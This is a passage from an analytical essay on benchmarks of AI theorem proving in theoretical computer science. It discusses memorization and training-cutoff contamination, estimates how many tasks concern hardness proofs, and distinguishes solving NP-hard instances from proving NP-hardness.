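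A sharper test for memorization would compare two models on the same theorems. Sixty-one theorems first appeared between January 1 and February 16, 2026, after the assumed training cutoff for Fable 5 but before the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. An unusually large lead for Sol on these theorems would suggest memorization, because their difficulty is the same for both models. The published tables don't show results for this group.

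We also can't apply the reassuring result to TCS-Bench, whose papers are much older. Of its 190 papers, 162 first appeared online before 2025, so people have had time to explain many of the proofs in textbooks, lectures and later papers. All 190 appeared before the cutoff that Yang and colleagues assume for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Pro has the same cutoff, we can't use TCS-Bench to compare the model's performance on papers from before and after that date.

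A model with internet access can look up a proof instead of remembering it. TCSExam includes 30 conjectures that were supposed to be open, and its graders accepted six submissions. 范 reports that in all six cases the model found a counterexample that OpenAI had already published and rewrote it in Lean. Yang and colleagues avoid this by running models offline. Paparas and colleagues forbid outside sources, but they used some models through web interfaces and don't say whether they switched off search.

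Some benchmarks avoid published proofs. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the answers are still known. Few such problems are available, and each can serve as an unseen test only once. Koucký and Rozhoň instead collect problems in theoretical computer science that were open on January 1, 2026, in *TCS500 benchmark*. A model trained before then can't have seen a solution, but the grader has no reference proof and the statement may be false. The collection also needs constant updating, so for each problem they estimate the probability that someone has since published a solution.

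### How many of the tasks are about hardness

Neither TCS-Bench nor TCSAlgBench has a separate score for hardness proofs. The titles of the 190 source papers for TCS-Bench give a rough estimate of how many of its tasks involve such proofs. Twenty titles mention a lower bound, hardness or completeness, but three of these concern the number of edges that certain graph structures need, which is not a question about computation. Only one title mentions NP-completeness, for the problem of deciding whether a set consists of all the sums of pairs from some other set.

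Counting only the titles that contain those words misses some hardness papers. The paper on Petri nets, a model of concurrent processes, proves that deciding whether a net can reach a given state takes an astronomical amount of time, but its title contains none of them. At least a dozen other titles suggest similar results, so between 10% and 20% of the papers are probably mainly about hardness. If these papers supplied as many tasks on average as the others, TCS-Bench has about 30 to 60 hardness tasks. The real number could be quite different, because a task from a hardness paper may be a minor lemma about graphs, and many papers about algorithms also prove a lower bound.

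GPT-5.6 Pro failed 96 tasks in total, so it could have scored 68% whether it failed all the hardness tasks or passed all of them. Even a separate score for the hardness tasks would be imprecise, because a result of 68% on 30 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

Some of these tasks may also have become pointless since the papers appeared. The list includes a paper on lower bounds that assume 3SUM is hard, and another that relies on Gap-ETH, a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The O(n^1.9992) algorithm that Bill Gasarch reported on the blog Computational Complexity refutes the 3SUM assumption, and the refutation of ETH also refutes Gap-ETH. Theorems that depend on these assumptions are now vacuously true. A model would find this hard to exploit because TCS-Bench bans outside citations, so its answer would have to include a full proof that the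 assumption is false.

In TCSAlgBench, papers on hardness of approximation and on exact running times are in the category "Other", along with graph algorithms, quantum computing, coding theory and cryptography. This category has 144 of the 398 theorems. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 35 of the 144 (24%), close to its overall average. Lower bounds also occur in categories such as learning theory, but many of these bounds are on how much data an algorithm needs, and their proofs typically use statistical arguments instead of reductions between problems.

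GPT-5.6 Sol's overall success rate of 23.6% is a poor guide to how well it proves any one kind of theorem. It proved 12 of the 30 theorems on algorithmic fairness but only two of the 33 on differential privacy, which concerns protecting individuals' data. Its success rate on hardness proofs could be just as far from the overall rate. Tests made up entirely of reductions, such as the one DiCicco and colleagues gave o1, are much smaller and have been run on older models.

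There is direct evidence that such systems can produce research-level hardness results. Lin and colleagues used Colosseum to help prove one about sparse least squares, the problem of fitting data with a formula that uses few variables. Known algorithms use a number of variables that grows in proportion to the condition number, a measure of how unstable the problem is. The result is that no efficient algorithm can reduce this growth to a smaller power of the condition number if a version of the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproved assumption about graphs, holds. This is a selected success, so it doesn't show how often Colosseum fails.

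### Solving hard problems and proving them hard

Some benchmarks with "NP" in their names test whether models can solve problems rather than prove them hard. NPHardEval (2023) and NPPC (2025) give models specific instances of problems, many of them NP-hard or NP-complete, such as a map with a list of distances or a graph to colour. The model has to find a solution, which a program can check. TCSExam has a similar section, in which models write a general program for a hard problem and the testers run it on many instances.

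A model can do well on a test that asks it to solve instances of NP-hard problems without being able to prove anything about hardness. To solve an instance of Independent Set, it only has to find k vertices with no edges between them. To prove the problem NP-hard by reduction from 3-SAT, it has to give a construction that works for every formula and show that the resulting graph has an independent set of size k only if the formula is satisfiable. A model may also know this reduction and still fail to find an independent set of size k in a graph with 200 vertices.

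A model's results on individual instances are also not evidence about whether the problem is hard. NP-hardness concerns how running time grows on the worst inputs, and many instances of NP-hard problems are easy, so Independent Set is still NP-hard even if a model solves every graph in a test. Failures may reflect the model's limits, because a model that makes arithmetic mistakes can fail even on a problem with a fast algorithm.
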